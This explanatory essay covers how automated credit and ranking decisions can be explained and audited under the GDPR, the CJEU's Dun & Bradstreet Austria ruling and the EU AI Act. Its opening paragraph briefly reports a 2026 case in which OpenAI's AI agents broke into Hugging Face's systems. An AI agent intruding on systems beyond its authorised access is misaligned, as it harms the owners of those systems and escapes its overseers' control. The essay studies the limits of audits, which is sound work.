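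Without legal requirements, a company largely sets the terms of an outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe a case from 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

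However, more internal information does not necessarily produce a better audit. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), a language model wrote audit reports on policy documents, and reviewers rated how well the reports' claims were grounded in the text. The average rating fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5 when evidence from inside another model replaced evidence from the text.

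### What European law gives an applicant

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that is made solely by automated means and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the law permits the decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can also contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

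According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, deals with how much the person is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. But the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, so the Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

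An expert appointed by that court recommended that CK receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended that the company give her a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse Dun & Bradstreet from explaining it. The company also had to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, not just the favourable one it had shown her.

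### Whether a counterfactual is enough

The Court of Justice wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling leaves that decision to the Austrian court and does not imply that every counterfactual would be sufficient.

The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data were used in the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not legally binding, adds that they should understand how the data were used. The fictional lender told its applicant about income and years worked but left out gender, so its explanation, though true, would seem to fall short. It would also defeat the main purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions, because the applicant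 could not challenge a use of gender that she did not know about. This is an inference from the judgment's general requirements, since the judgment does not discuss selective explanations directly.

An explanation that covered each item of data would satisfy the wording better. The lender could say how much more the applicant would have needed to earn, how much longer she would have needed to work, and whether the result would have been different for a man. This would give the lender less room to cherry-pick than a single counterfactual would, but the applicant would still have to trust the answers.

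### Who can check the lender's answer

The Court ruled that a company wanting to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

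This makes it easier for authorities and courts than for applicants to detect a misleading explanation. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks, and binds their staff to professional secrecy. The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by the decision, so a journalist or researcher cannot use it to demand explanations of decisions about other people, though they could ask applicants to share theirs. The judgment does not address whether an authority can require a company to run new test applications through its model.

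In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) write that the EU's AI Act has a similar limitation. They say Article 74 gives regulators access to test data and a system's outputs, but does not always let them obtain outputs for new inputs. Without those outputs, a regulator cannot test whether changing an applicant's sex changes the result.

The regulator could train a surrogate model on the recorded decisions and query that instead, but the results may depend on which surrogate it uses. Rawal and colleagues repeated an earlier audit of how Amazon ranks products, using several surrogates that predicted the rankings with 69% to 72% accuracy. The explanations differed between surrogates on which features mattered. A company could therefore dispute an unfavourable finding by pointing to another surrogate that was just as accurate.

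The Rule of Thumb method needs only recorded inputs and outputs. It learns how much each feature helps to predict the system's decisions, including when other features are unknown. On the Amazon data, it found that whether Amazon itself sold a product was important, which the surrogates' explanations had missed. But a feature can predict a decision without influencing it, as with the negation words in text. A regulator could use such a result to decide what to investigate, but would need to query the system to find out which features it used.
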